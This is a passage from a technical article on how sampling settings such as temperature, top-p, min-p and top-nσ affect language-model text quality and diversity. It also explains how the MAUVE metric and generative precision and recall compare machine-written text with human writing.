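| Temperature 1.0 | −3.07 | 21.5 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Top-p 0.6 | −1.36 | 3.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Top-p 0.8 | −1.78 | 5.9 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
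| Top-p 0.95 | −2.21 | 9.1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Top-k 10 | −1.90 | 6.7 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Top-k 50 | −2.23 | 9.3 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Human text | −2.74 | 15.5 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The scores change most between temperatures 0.3 and 0.9. Below 0.3, the texts are close to greedy output. Above 0.9, n-gram diversity and MAUVE level off while perplexity keeps climbing, passing the human value somewhere between 0.9 and 1.0. With top-k sampling, the scores level off even sooner. Raising *k* from 10 to 50 does not change MAUVE, and diversity never gets near the human level.

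Ancestral sampling, which is temperature 1 without truncation, does much better than it did with GPT-2 Large. Its MAUVE is slightly above that of top-p 0.95, and its n-gram diversity matches human text almost exactly. One possible reason is that newer models put less probability on bad tokens. Another is that the texts are only a quarter as long as those in the GPT-2 experiment, so there are fewer chances for one bad token to derail the rest. The sweep cannot separate these explanations. The highest MAUVE in the sweep is at temperature 1, its upper limit, so the sweep does not show where MAUVE peaks. Garces Arias and colleagues also did not combine temperature with truncation, although people often use them together.

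Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, included temperatures above 1. To test whether detectors of machine-written text work under unusual settings, they had Llama 3.2 3B, a base model, write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 settings, with at most 512 tokens per text. One of their measures, MTLD, is the average number of words a text runs before the share of distinct words falls below 0.72, so a low value means that words recur quickly.

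| Setting | MTLD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 94.6 | 14.3 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 38.5 | 4.1 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 70.2 | 11.1 |
| Temperature 1.0 | 121.4 | 38.1 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 684.8 | 612 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 15,265 | 14,476 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 69.8 | 10.4 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 83.7 | 19.1 |
| Top-k 100 | 81.7 | 11.1 |
| η-sampling, 0.0001 | 93.5 | 17.4 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 428 | 108 |
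| Repetition penalty 1.30 | 5,571 | 737 |

Dubois and colleagues judged five settings closest to human lexical diversity: temperature 1, top-p 0.95, top-k 100, locally typical sampling at 0.95, and η-sampling at 0.0001. η-sampling drops tokens below a probability cutoff, which it lowers when the distribution is more spread out. At 0.0001, it came within about 1% of the human MTLD.

Different scores favour different settings, however. Locally typical sampling at a threshold of 0.3 had a perplexity of 13.7, the nearest to human text, but an MTLD of only 74.8. Top-k with *k* = 1,000 had an MTLD closer to that of human text than *k* = 100 did, but a perplexity of 73.7. Some perplexities also look erratic. Locally typical sampling gave 6.5 at 0.8, 307 at 0.9 and 19.7 at 0.95. A few texts with very high perplexity can produce such a spike if the average is over perplexities instead of surprises.

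A small increase in temperature raises perplexity far more above 1 than below it. Going from 0.9 to 1.0 multiplied perplexity by about three, and going from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplied it by sixteen. The largest MTLD values exceed the length of the texts, so they must be extrapolations from texts that almost never reused a word.

Even mild-sounding repetition penalties cause similar damage. If a token already in the text has a logit of 20, a penalty of 1.05 divides it to 19.05, which cuts the token's odds against an unused token by about 60%. A penalty of 1.30 cuts them by 99%. After a few hundred tokens, the text already contains "the", "of", the comma and most other common tokens, so the penalty shifts probability from tokens that fluent prose needs to rarer ones. Perplexity rose to 108 at the smallest penalty tested, even though the repetition score improved.

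### High temperatures and the candidate set

The sudden breakdown above temperature 1 follows from the temperature formula and the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 98%, and 128,000 other tokens share the remaining 2% equally, so each has a probability of about 1 in 6 million. Temperature 2 takes the square root of every probability before rescaling. This barely changes the top token's value but makes each of the others thousands of times larger. After rescaling, the other tokens' combined share rises from 2% to 98%. Their share is 43% at temperature 1.3 and 79% at 1.5, but almost zero at 0.7.

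An evenly spread tail is the worst case. In real distributions, most unlikely tokens have far smaller probabilities than in an even tail, so the collapse happens at a higher temperature. In the rainbow example in the first section, "light" still had 34.4% of the probability at temperature 3. The temperature at which a model breaks down therefore depends on the shape of its tail.

Roush and colleagues measured what this does to samplers. Their November 2026 study covers 29 instruction-tuned models with downloadable weights and 1 to 122 billion parameters. In the test that forced ten of the models to write 16,000 tokens, the software logged the size of the candidate set at every step. One of the ten, gpt-oss-120b, graded passages from all the stories on a scale of 1 to 10. In the table, temperature comes before truncation.

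| Sampler | Median candidate set, T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | Grade of opening, T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 2 | 41,508 | 89,581 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Top-k 50 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 1 | 10 | 54 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| P-less | 1 | 1 | 21 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Top-nσ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Two of these samplers, top-H and p-less, are recent. Top-H adds tokens, most likely first, until the entropy of the set reaches a fixed share of the full distribution's entropy. P-less has no threshold to tune. It keeps each token whose probability is at least the chance that two independent draws from the distribution would give the same token.

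At temperature 1, truncation helps, but the choice of truncation rule hardly matters. When nine of the models wrote long texts and could end them at any point, 90% to 93% of the texts stayed coherent and free of loops under each rule, compared with 78% under ancestral sampling.

At temperature 2, the truncation rules give very different results. Top-p 0.9 kept a median of about 90,000 candidates, most of the vocabulary, up from 2. Of the long pieces that could stop naturally, 1% were still coherent and free of loops with top-p, compared with 69% with min-p and 93% with top-nσ.

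A repetition score would not have detected top-p's failure at temperature 2. In the forced 16,000-token stories, 95% of the top-p texts ended in a loop at temperature 1, but none did at temperature 2, because the output had become random tokens, which do not repeat. Top-nσ texts kept their grades at temperature 2, but 71% of them still ended in loops. Top-nσ leaves a median of one candidate token per step, so there is often only one token to pick, whatever the temperature.

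To test whether the size of the candidate set explains quality, Roush and colleagues ran 22 sampler settings at seven temperatures from 0.7 to 3 on eight models. Across the 133 combinations for which they had logs of the candidate sets, the rank correlation between typical set size and grade was −0.77, so larger sets went with worse text. No combination that kept more than about 100 tokens per step produced usable writing. Changing a threshold mostly changed the temperature at which the sampler failed. Min-p at 0.02 failed above 1.3, min-p at 0.1 failed above 1.6, and min-p at 0.3 was still fine at 2.5. Every top-p threshold they tried had failed by 1.6.

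The correlation alone does not prove that large candidate sets cause bad text, because high temperature also spreads probability more evenly among the good candidates, which could make the text worse by itself. Roush and colleagues therefore chose each candidate set at temperature 1 and applied the higher temperature only inside it. Four models generated texts of 8,000 tokens both this way and with the higher temperature applied before truncation.

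| Sampler | Grade at T = 1 | T = 2, temperature first | T = 2, truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Top-k 50 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Top-H 0.4 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| Min-p 0.1 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 4.6 |
| P-less | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

Top-H, min-p and P-less no longer collapsed, so the enlarged set probably caused their collapse. Flatter probabilities among good candidates did no visible harm, even at temperature 3. Top-k did not improve because it keeps fifty tokens in either order, which is too many when only one or two make sense.

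The scores for top-p recovered only partly. At temperature 1, top-p kept a median of 2 candidate tokens but a mean of 73, because it keeps many unlikely tokens whenever the model spreads probability widely. A high temperature then makes those unlikely tokens almost as probable as the good ones.

Roush and colleagues took all these grades from language models and did not ask human readers. A second grading model ranked the settings in nearly the same order. They also repeated the order test on tasks with fixed scoring rules, such as turning a web page into a table. Truncating first raised the score for top-p 0.95 from 1% to 25% at temperature 1.5, and the score for min-p 0.1 from 15% to 25% at temperature 2.

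### Why the settings do less on instruction-tuned models

Below temperature 1, instruction-tuned models respond much less to their sampling settings than base models do. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, explain this with a quantity they call the branching factor. It is the exponential of the entropy per token:

$$B=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *Y* the model's output and *N* its length in tokens. A branching factor of 12 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. The branching factor reflects the entropy part of generation perplexity but not the divergence part. The calculation used for the GPT-2 table gives a branching factor of about 13 for GPT-2 Large with top-p 0.95.

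Yang and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks that included news and story writing, drawing 50 samples per prompt at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9. Overall, instruction tuning made the branching factor two to five times smaller. The drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, for instance from 12 to 1.2.

With 1.2 effective choices, neither top-p nor a lower temperature can change the distribution much. Consistent with this, Roush and colleagues' logs show that top-p 0.9 at temperature 1 left their instruction-tuned models a single candidate on 46% of steps. Lowering the temperature first cannot change the output on those steps.

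Yang and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning mainly steers a model towards predictable text that the base model could already produce. When they started a base model's answer with a few words in the style of a tuned model, its branching factor also dropped quickly. If they are right, a sampler that works one token at a time is unlikely to restore variety, because the opening words already determine much of what follows.

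*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) tests this more directly. They took 44 writing prompts from an online forum, along with short stories that people had written for them, and had models write stories for the same prompts. A judge then decided which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a reference story, ignoring style, names and setting. A model's self-similarity is how often the judge chose its story when the reference was by the same model. This would be about 50% if the model's stories were no more similar to each other than to other stories.

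In a pool of ten models and human writers, most models scored above 80%, while people scored 30.8%. A person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's story on the same prompt. Human judgments in a smaller check were consistent with this, but the check included only eleven such comparisons.

D K and Hatzel then varied the sampler on OLMo 3 7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. They used five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0 and four top-p thresholds from 0.85 to 1, and tested the model after each of three stages of training:

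- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers.
- Preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers where one is marked as better.
- Reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its own answers.

Top-p had no consistent effect on how similar the stories were. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the model's self-similarity from 99.2% to 76.9% immediately after supervised fine-tuning, but made little difference after either of the later training stages. Even at temperature 1.0, the supervised fine-tuned version's stories were rarely closer to human stories than to other models' stories.

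The sweep covers one family of models, stories of a few hundred words and temperatures up to 1, so it does not show that temperature fails to increase variety in general. The result also depends on the judge, a small model trained on GPT-5's judgements. It agreed with human annotators 77% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time.

It does show that variety in wording doesn't always bring variety in plot. A higher temperature could change many words in a story, improving its Self-BLEU or distinct-4 score, without changing the plot. Temperatures above 1 with a small, fixed candidate set might do better. Roush and colleagues found such text readable, but they mainly measured quality, loops and success on tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether the texts differ more from one another.

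### Text length and the choice of model

Repetition depends heavily on length. In the forced 16,000-token stories at temperature 1, 95% of top-p texts and 41% of ancestral samples ended in a loop. When Roush and colleagues let the models stop and asked them to continue each time they did, the figures fell to 50% and 4%. The loop rate in one of these tests is a poor guide to the rate in the other, or in a 256-token continuation.

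MAUVE also falls as texts get longer, which Pillutla and colleagues observed at every GPT-2 size they plotted. They counted this in its favour, since long GPT-2 texts do wander off topic. Generation perplexity showed no steady trend with length for the small and large models. The drop in MAUVE is another reason to be careful with the good scores for ancestral sampling in the 256-token sweep, because the same settings might score worse over 1,000 tokens.

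The branching factor usually shrinks as a model writes, so a sampler can affect the choice of tokens most near the beginning of a text. Yang and colleagues raised it again by inserting unexpected text, which suggests that it shrinks because the model's own output makes the next tokens easier to predict. Prompt length seems to matter less. Roush and colleagues had models continue novels from points between 2,000 and 128,000 tokens in, and at temperature 1 or below, tight and loose samplers received similar grades at every point.

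The kind of model matters at least as much as the length. For the base models in these studies, text generated at temperature 0.7 is clearly more repetitive than human writing, and values near 1 come closest to it. Instruction-tuned models may give much the same result anywhere from 0.7 to 1, but the temperature at which they stop producing sensible text varies. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested thirteen such models on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. These tasks have one right answer, so they don't measure style or variety, but they show when a model's output stops making sense.

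Without truncation, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered the multiple-choice scores of six of the thirteen models by 17 to 38 percentage points. The other seven lost at most 10. These six lost points because they ran on until the length limit or never stated an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. Among the outputs that La Rosa had a model inspect, every Llama 3.1 8B text that hit the limit at 1.3 was degenerate, while those that hit it at 0.7 were long but not degenerate.

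At temperature 1.3, every truncation rule recovered much of the lost accuracy on the fragile models. On the six robust models that La Rosa ran with truncation, no rule improved accuracy at 0.7 or 1.0, though with only 50 questions per task, La Rosa could not rule out gains of up to 9 points. Most default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0, so the choice of truncation rule probably makes little difference to most users on tasks like these.

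Post-training also changes the outcome. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points, while Hermes 3, which a different developer trained from the same base model, lost 19. The same settings can also give candidate sets of very different sizes on different models. At temperature 1.5 with top-p 0.9, Roush and colleagues found a median of one candidate per step for Gemma 4 31B, and medians between 28,000 and 143,000 for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 27B and OLMo 3.1 32B. They suspect that Gemma's cap on its logits keeps the distribution peaked when the temperature rises, but they did not test this.

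## How does MAUVE compare machine text with human text?

MAUVE scores a system, meaning a language model together with its sampler settings, by how closely its texts as a group resemble human texts. Pillutla and colleagues treat each group as a probability distribution over all possible texts. *P* gives the probability that a person would write each text, and *Q* gives the probability that the system would. (In the derivation for generation perplexity, *p* stood for a scoring model. Here *P* is human writing.)

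*Q* can differ from *P* in two ways:

- **Type I error:** the system produces text that people would hardly ever write, such as a page that repeats one sentence.
- **Type II error:** the system fails to produce kinds of text that people do write. Truncation can cause this, because it removes unusual words and everything that would have followed from them.

One system can make both errors. Greedy decoding from GPT-2 mostly produces repetitive loops, which people don't write, so it leaves out nearly all human text.

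### Measuring the two errors

The KL divergence, which formed one of the two parts of generation perplexity, can measure both errors. To find the divergence of *P* from *Q*, draw a text from *P*, work out how many times more probable it is under *P* than under *Q*, take the logarithm, and average over many draws:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The order of the two distributions matters. KL(*P*‖*Q*) averages over human texts, so it is large when people often write things that the system rarely does (a Type II error). KL(*Q*‖*P*) averages over machine texts, so it is large when the system often writes things that people rarely do (a Type I error).

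Either divergence becomes infinite if a text has some probability under one distribution and none under the other. Truncation guarantees this because, as with test-set perplexity, one human word outside the candidate set gives the whole passage a probability of zero. The Type II error of a truncating system is therefore infinite, whether the system is good or bad.

Pillutla and colleagues avoid the infinities by comparing both distributions with a mixture of the two:

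$$R_\lambda=\lambda P+(1-\lambda)Q$$

A draw from *R* is a human text with probability λ and a machine text otherwise. KL(*Q*‖*R*) is the "soft" Type I error and KL(*P*‖*R*) the soft Type II error. Both are finite for any λ between 0 and 1, because *R* gives nonzero probability to every text that *P* or *Q* can produce. At λ = 1/2, *R* gives each text at least half its probability under *P*, so the ratio *P*/*R* is never above 2 and KL(*P*‖*R*) is never above log 2, or about 0.69.

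The value of λ affects the relative size of the two errors. When λ is close to 1, the mixture is nearly all human text, so the soft Type I error is close to KL(*Q*‖*P*) and the soft Type II error is close to zero. When λ is close to 0, the mixture is nearly all machine text, so the soft Type II error is close to KL(*P*‖*Q*) and the soft Type I error is close to zero. MAUVE therefore uses the whole range of λ to capture both errors.

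Mixtures are also the best possible middle ground. For any other distribution *S*,

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|S)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|S)=\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)+\mathrm{KL}(R_\lambda\|S)$$

The last term is positive unless *S* equals the mixture, so no *S* can make both divergences smaller than the mixture does. Generation perplexity instead uses a single fixed outside distribution, the scoring model.

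### From texts to a score

Mixing does not make the divergences computable. Nobody knows the probability that a person would write a given article, and the sum runs over more texts than anyone could list. Samples alone don't help either, since 5,000 human articles and 5,000 machine articles will have no text in common. MAUVE therefore groups similar texts and compares how often each group occurs. The standard procedure has eight steps:

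1. **Collect the texts.** The GPT-2 comparison in the previous section used 5,000 human web articles and 5,000 machine versions. The human-written prompt counts as part of each machine text.
2. **Embed them.** An embedding model, by default GPT-2 Large, turns each text into a vector of 1,280 numbers. Similar texts tend to get vectors that are close together, though what counts as similar depends on the embedding model.
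3. **Cluster them.** A standard compression method (principal component analysis) shortens the vectors while keeping 90% of their variance. The k-means algorithm then sorts them into clusters, 500 by default. It places 500 centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats. Human and machine texts go in together, so both sets share the same clusters.
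4. **Count.** The share of human texts in each cluster gives one histogram, and the share of machine texts gives another. These stand in for *P* and *Q*.
5. **Mix** the two histograms with weight λ to get *R*.
6. **Compute** KL(*Q*‖*R*) and KL(*P*‖*R*), which are now sums over 500 clusters.
7. **Convert** each divergence *d* to exp(−*c* × *d*). A divergence of 0 becomes 1, and larger ones fall towards 0. The scaling constant *c*, usually 5, stretches the scores without changing the order of the systems.
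8. **Sweep** λ over a grid from 0 to 1, plot the resulting points, and measure the area under the curve.

As a formula, MAUVE is

$$\mathrm{MAUVE}(P,Q)=\text{area under }\left\{\left(e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R_\lambda)},\ e^{-c\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|R_\lambda)}\right):0<\lambda<1\right\}$$

Pillutla and colleagues (2023) add half a text to every cluster's count so that no cluster's share is exactly zero. With 5,000 texts and 500 clusters, this spreads about 5% of each histogram evenly over all the clusters, which makes the machine and human histograms look slightly more alike. Once the texts had been turned into vectors, clustering 5,000 machine texts and computing the score took one to three minutes on a single processor core, while Self-BLEU took about seven hours.

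### A worked example

Suppose there are only two clusters, news reports and personal stories. Half of the human texts are in each, so *P* = (0.5, 0.5). The system writes news 80% of the time, so *Q* = (0.8, 0.2). At λ = 1/2 the mixture is (0.65, 0.35), and the two divergences are

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|R)=0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.65}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.35}=0.047$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R)=0.8\log\frac{0.8}{0.65}+0.2\log\frac{0.2}{0.35}=0.054$$

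With *c* = 5, the Type I coordinate is exp(−5 × 0.054) = 0.76 and the Type II coordinate is exp(−5 × 0.047) = 0.79. With *c* = 1, both would be 0.95, which is hard to tell from a perfect match. Other values of λ give the rest of the curve.

| λ | Mixture | Soft Type I error | Soft Type II error | Point on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0 | 0.223 | (1.00, 0.33) |
| 0.25 | (0.725, 0.275) | 0.015 | 0.113 | (0.93, 0.57) |
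| 0.5 | (0.65, 0.35) | 0.054 | 0.047 | (0.76, 0.79) |
| 0.75 | (0.575, 0.425) | 0.113 | 0.011 | (0.57, 0.94) |
| Near 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.193 | 0 | (0.38, 1.00) |

The curve starts at a height of 1, stays there until the horizontal coordinate reaches 0.38, and then bends down to 0.33 at the right-hand edge. The flat part contributes 0.38 to the area under the curve and the rest about 0.50, so the MAUVE score is 0.88. This score is not a percentage of overlap, since the two histograms have only 70% of their probability in common.

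The lowest possible score is slightly above zero. If human and machine texts never share a cluster, the curve consists of the points ((1 − λ)⁵, λ⁵), and the area under it is 1/252, or about 0.004. In the 2021 paper, greedy text from Grover, a 2019 model built to write news articles, scored 0.005, so its clusters barely overlapped with those of human news.

### How loops and truncation bend the curve

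Two more invented systems show what each error does. In this example, people write news, stories and some poems. The looping system writes all three in the right proportions, but a fifth of its texts get stuck in loops. The over-truncated system doesn't loop, but it never writes poems.

| Kind of text | People | Looping system | Over-truncated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
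| Personal stories | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Poems | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Loops | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

With *c* = 5 and no smoothing, their curves pass through these points, with the Type I coordinate first:

| λ | Looping system | Over-truncated system |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | (1.00, 0.33) | (1.00, 0) |
| 0.1 | (0.99, 0.37) | (0.90, 0.23) |
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.59) | (0.59, 0.80) |
| 0.9 | (0.23, 0.90) | (0.37, 0.99) |
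| Near 1 | (0, 1.00) | (0.33, 1.00) |

When λ is near 1, the mixture is almost all human text and contains hardly any loops, so the looping system's Type I coordinate falls to zero. When λ is near 0, the mixture is almost all machine text, which for the over-truncated system contains hardly any poems, so that system's Type II coordinate falls to zero. On a plot, the looping curve sags on the left and the over-truncated curve sags on the right, and they cross at about (0.67, 0.67).

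The middle of the curve is a poor guide to the kind of error a system makes, and the ends show it more clearly. At λ = 1/2, the looping system's soft Type II error (0.105) is more than twice its soft Type I error (0.044), even though the system leaves out nothing that people write. This happens because each loop replaces a news report, a story or a poem, so the system writes all of these less often than people do.

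Both systems share 80% of their probability with human writing, more than the 70% in the two-cluster example, but their MAUVE score is lower, at 0.75 against 0.88. Because of the logarithm in the KL divergence, leaving out a kind of text altogether, or adding one that people never write, lowers the score much more than getting the proportions wrong.

### What a single number discards

The looping system and the over-truncated system get exactly the same score because MAUVE is symmetric. Exchanging *P* and *Q* in the formula swaps the two axes, which flips the curve over the diagonal and leaves the area unchanged, so MAUVE(*P*, *Q*) always equals MAUVE(*Q*, *P*). Human writing covers 80% of the looping system's output and nothing else, and the over-truncated system's output covers human writing in the same way.

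The same thing happens with real texts. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2024) compares a reference corpus of world news and sport articles with two other sets. One contains only world news, so it lacks variety, and the other is divided evenly between world news, sport, business and science, so half of it is off topic. The two sets had almost identical MAUVE scores. If the clusters separated the topics perfectly, the formula would give both sets 0.28.

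Real generators can also get nearly equal scores while making different errors. The smallest Grover model scored 0.700 with ancestral sampling and 0.701 with the best of five top-p thresholds. Its curves show that top-p sampling had a slightly smaller Type I error and a larger Type II error, so it produced less degenerate text but also covered less of what human journalists write.

Replacing the area with another summary of the curve does not help. In 2023, Pillutla and colleagues tried averaging the two soft errors over all values of λ, and also using only the point at λ = 1/2, which gives a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Both summaries ranked systems in the same order as MAUVE, and both are just as symmetric. The curve itself contains the missing information, and their software returns it along with the score.

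### Separating the errors with precision and recall

Research on image generators offers another way to keep the two errors apart. Generative precision is the share of the system's output that people could have produced, and generative recall is the share of human output that the system could have produced:

$$\text{Precision}=Q(\mathrm{Supp}(P)),\qquad \text{Recall}=P(\mathrm{Supp}(Q))$$

The support of *P*, written Supp(*P*), is the set of texts with a probability above zero under *P*. The looping system has precision 0.8 and recall 1, and the over-truncated system has precision 1 and recall 0.8.

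With real samples, it is hard to decide which texts people "could have" written. Le Bronnec and colleagues embed 4,000 human and 4,000 machine texts with GPT-2 Large and compress the vectors. They draw a ball around each human text, just large enough to reach its fourth-nearest human neighbour. Precision is the share of machine texts that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is the share of human texts that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the machine texts. On the news-topic test, precision and recall distinguished the sets that MAUVE could not.

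But precision and recall ignore proportions. The system that wrote 80% news and 20% stories would score a perfect 1 on both. In theory they ignore temperature too, because no temperature above zero gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, therefore base their mathematical analysis on a version that compares probabilities:

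$$\alpha_\mu=\sum_x\min\big(\mu P(x),\,Q(x)\big),\qquad \beta_\mu=\sum_x\min\big(P(x),\,Q(x)/\mu\big)$$

(They write μ as λ, but it is unrelated to MAUVE's λ.) For very large μ, α is the ordinary precision, and for very small μ, β is the ordinary recall. At μ = 1, both equal the overlap between the distributions, which is 0.7 in the two-cluster example. Verine and colleagues still use the balls for generated stories, because computing α and β requires the human probabilities.

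On GPT-2, the ball method ranked systems the wrong way round. Pillutla and colleagues tested it on web text in 2023, with every neighbour number from 1 to 25, and found the same trends each time:

| Change | What they expected | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Precision and recall rise | Recall rose, but precision fell |
| Top-p threshold from 0.9 to 1 | Precision is best at 0.9 to 0.95, recall at 1 | Precision was best at 1, recall at 0.9 |
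| Longer text | Precision falls | Precision rose |

By this measure, ancestral sampling, which is prone to gibberish, produced the most human-like text, and top-p 0.9, which cuts the most tokens, came closest to the variety of human writing. Pillutla and colleagues do not explain why these results are the reverse of what one would expect. The method is known to be sensitive to outliers. An unusual human text has distant neighbours and therefore a very large ball, which could include gibberish. That might explain the inflated precision, but not why top-p 0.9 had the best recall.

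The results for newer models look more sensible. Le Bronnec and colleagues had Llama 2, Mistral and other models continue ten-word openings from web articles. Chat models had higher precision and lower recall than their base models, which fits the evidence that instruction tuning narrows a model's output. Larger models had higher recall, as with GPT-2. When the models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, higher recall was associated with greater variety, as measured by Self-BLEU and distinct-4, and higher precision with higher MAUVE scores. Precision also tended to agree with quality ratings, and recall with diversity ratings, but these ratings came from GPT-3.5 rather than people.

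Verine and colleagues used the same method on stories. Lowering the temperature raised precision and reduced recall. Raising it did little for recall at first and then reduced it too. They attribute the breakdown at high temperatures to the extra probability going mostly to unacceptable tokens rather than to good ones that had too little. They estimate that in story writing, fewer than 4% of tokens cover 90% of the probability. Less random sampling made the stories more precise but made text less precise in the GPT-2 test. This may be partly because the two groups prepared the vectors differently, but nobody has run both versions on the same texts.

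Precision and recall can also conflict with MAUVE. Verine and colleagues trained OLMo 1B, a small open model, on stories using several methods, three of them designed to raise recall, and sampled from each version at temperature 1.

| Training method | MAUVE | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.104 | 81.4 | 8.9 |
| Trunc-R | 0.073 | 85.5 | 9.3 |
| c-Div | 0.068 | 54.2 | 11.9 |
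| λ-PR | 0.096 | 81.3 | 12.6 |

Trunc-R and c-Div have nearly the same MAUVE score, although their precision differs by 31 points. Trunc-R has higher precision and recall than standard training but a lower MAUVE score. It may have made the proportions of different kinds of story less like those in human text, which would affect MAUVE but not precision or recall. The differences may also be noise, since the gains in precision and recall are only 4.1 and 0.4 points and the table gives no margins of error.

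## Does MAUVE agree with human readers?

The main evidence that MAUVE tracks human judgement is a 2021 test by Pillutla and colleagues, in which the score ranked eight GPT-2 settings almost exactly as readers did. Later tests on other decoding methods found clear disagreements with human readers.

### The 2021 test

The eight settings were the four sizes of GPT-2, each with ancestral sampling and with top-p sampling. Human text was a ninth source, which makes 36 possible pairs. The researchers collected 90 ratings for each pair on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. A total of 214 people took part.

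Each worker read the opening of a web page and two continuations of 200 to 256 tokens, then chose which continuation was more interesting or creative, which made more sense, and which was more likely to be written by a human. The researchers had picked 1,831 usable openings by hand from a set of 5,000 that included error messages and page headers. They threw out answers that took less than 25 seconds and split ties at random.

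To turn the pairwise choices into a ranking, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source *i* a score *w* so that

$$\Pr(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_i-w_j)/100}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points means a 73% chance. Human text scored 47.3 for human-likeness. The table compares the readers' scores for the eight machine settings with MAUVE and with generation perplexity. For perplexity, the setting closest to the human value ranks best.

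| GPT-2 setting | Readers' score | Rank by readers | MAUVE | Rank by MAUVE | Rank by perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL, top-p | 15.7 | 1 | 0.940 | 1 | 2 |
| Large, top-p | 12.6 | 2 | 0.936 | 2 | 1 |
| XL, ancestral | 9.0 | 3 | 0.882 | 4 | 6 |
| Medium, top-p | −3.4 | 4 | 0.915 | 3 | 3 |
| Large, ancestral | −6.9 | 5 | 0.845 | 6 | 5 |
| Small, top-p | −15.8 | 6 | 0.878 | 5 | 4 |
| Small, ancestral | −27.5 | 7 | 0.589 | 7 | 7 |
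| Medium, ancestral | −30.8 | 8 | 0.373 | 8 | 8 |

The Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If *d* is the difference between a setting's two ranks and *n* is the number of settings, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For human-likeness, MAUVE's ranks differ from the readers' by one place for four settings, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/504 = 0.952. For perplexity they add up to 16, which gives 0.810. MAUVE's correlations for interest and sense are lower, at 0.810 and 0.857, but still higher than perplexity's 0.643 and 0.738. The Zipf coefficient has a correlation of 0.833 for human-likeness, even though it ignores word order.

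MAUVE and the readers ranked two pairs of systems differently. Readers found GPT-2 XL with ancestral sampling more human-like than GPT-2 Medium with top-p, and GPT-2 Large with ancestral sampling more human-like than GPT-2 Small with top-p. In both cases MAUVE was higher for the smaller model. Text length may explain this. The readers saw at most 256 tokens, while the MAUVE scores came from texts of up to 1,024 tokens, in which ancestral sampling has more chances to go wrong.

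In 2023, Pillutla and colleagues repeated the analysis to allow for MAUVE's small variation from run to run. They moved each setting's score up or down by one standard deviation, in whichever combination agreed least with the readers. This reverses two near-ties, one between XL and Large with top-p (0.955 and 0.952 in the 2023 version of the score) and the other between XL with ancestral sampling and Small with top-p (0.908 and 0.906). The sum of squared rank differences rises from 4 to 12, and the correlation falls to 0.857. Perplexity's correlation stays at 0.810 because its gaps between settings are much larger than its noise.

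### What eight settings can show

Under the stricter rule, the sum of squared differences is 12 for MAUVE and 16 for perplexity. That gap is too small to show that MAUVE is the better guide. Even the wider gap, 4 against 16, depends on a few places in a list of eight.

The readers' ranking was also easy to guess. Without looking at any text, one could rank larger models above smaller ones and, at each size, top-p above ancestral sampling. That ranking would have a correlation of 0.881 with the readers' ranking (the squared rank differences sum to 10), which is higher than perplexity's correlation and MAUVE's worst case but lower than MAUVE's original 0.952. The test therefore shows that MAUVE detects the effects of model size and sampling method, which are large and were already known. It provides little evidence on whether MAUVE can rank systems of similar quality, which is what people usually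 need a score for.

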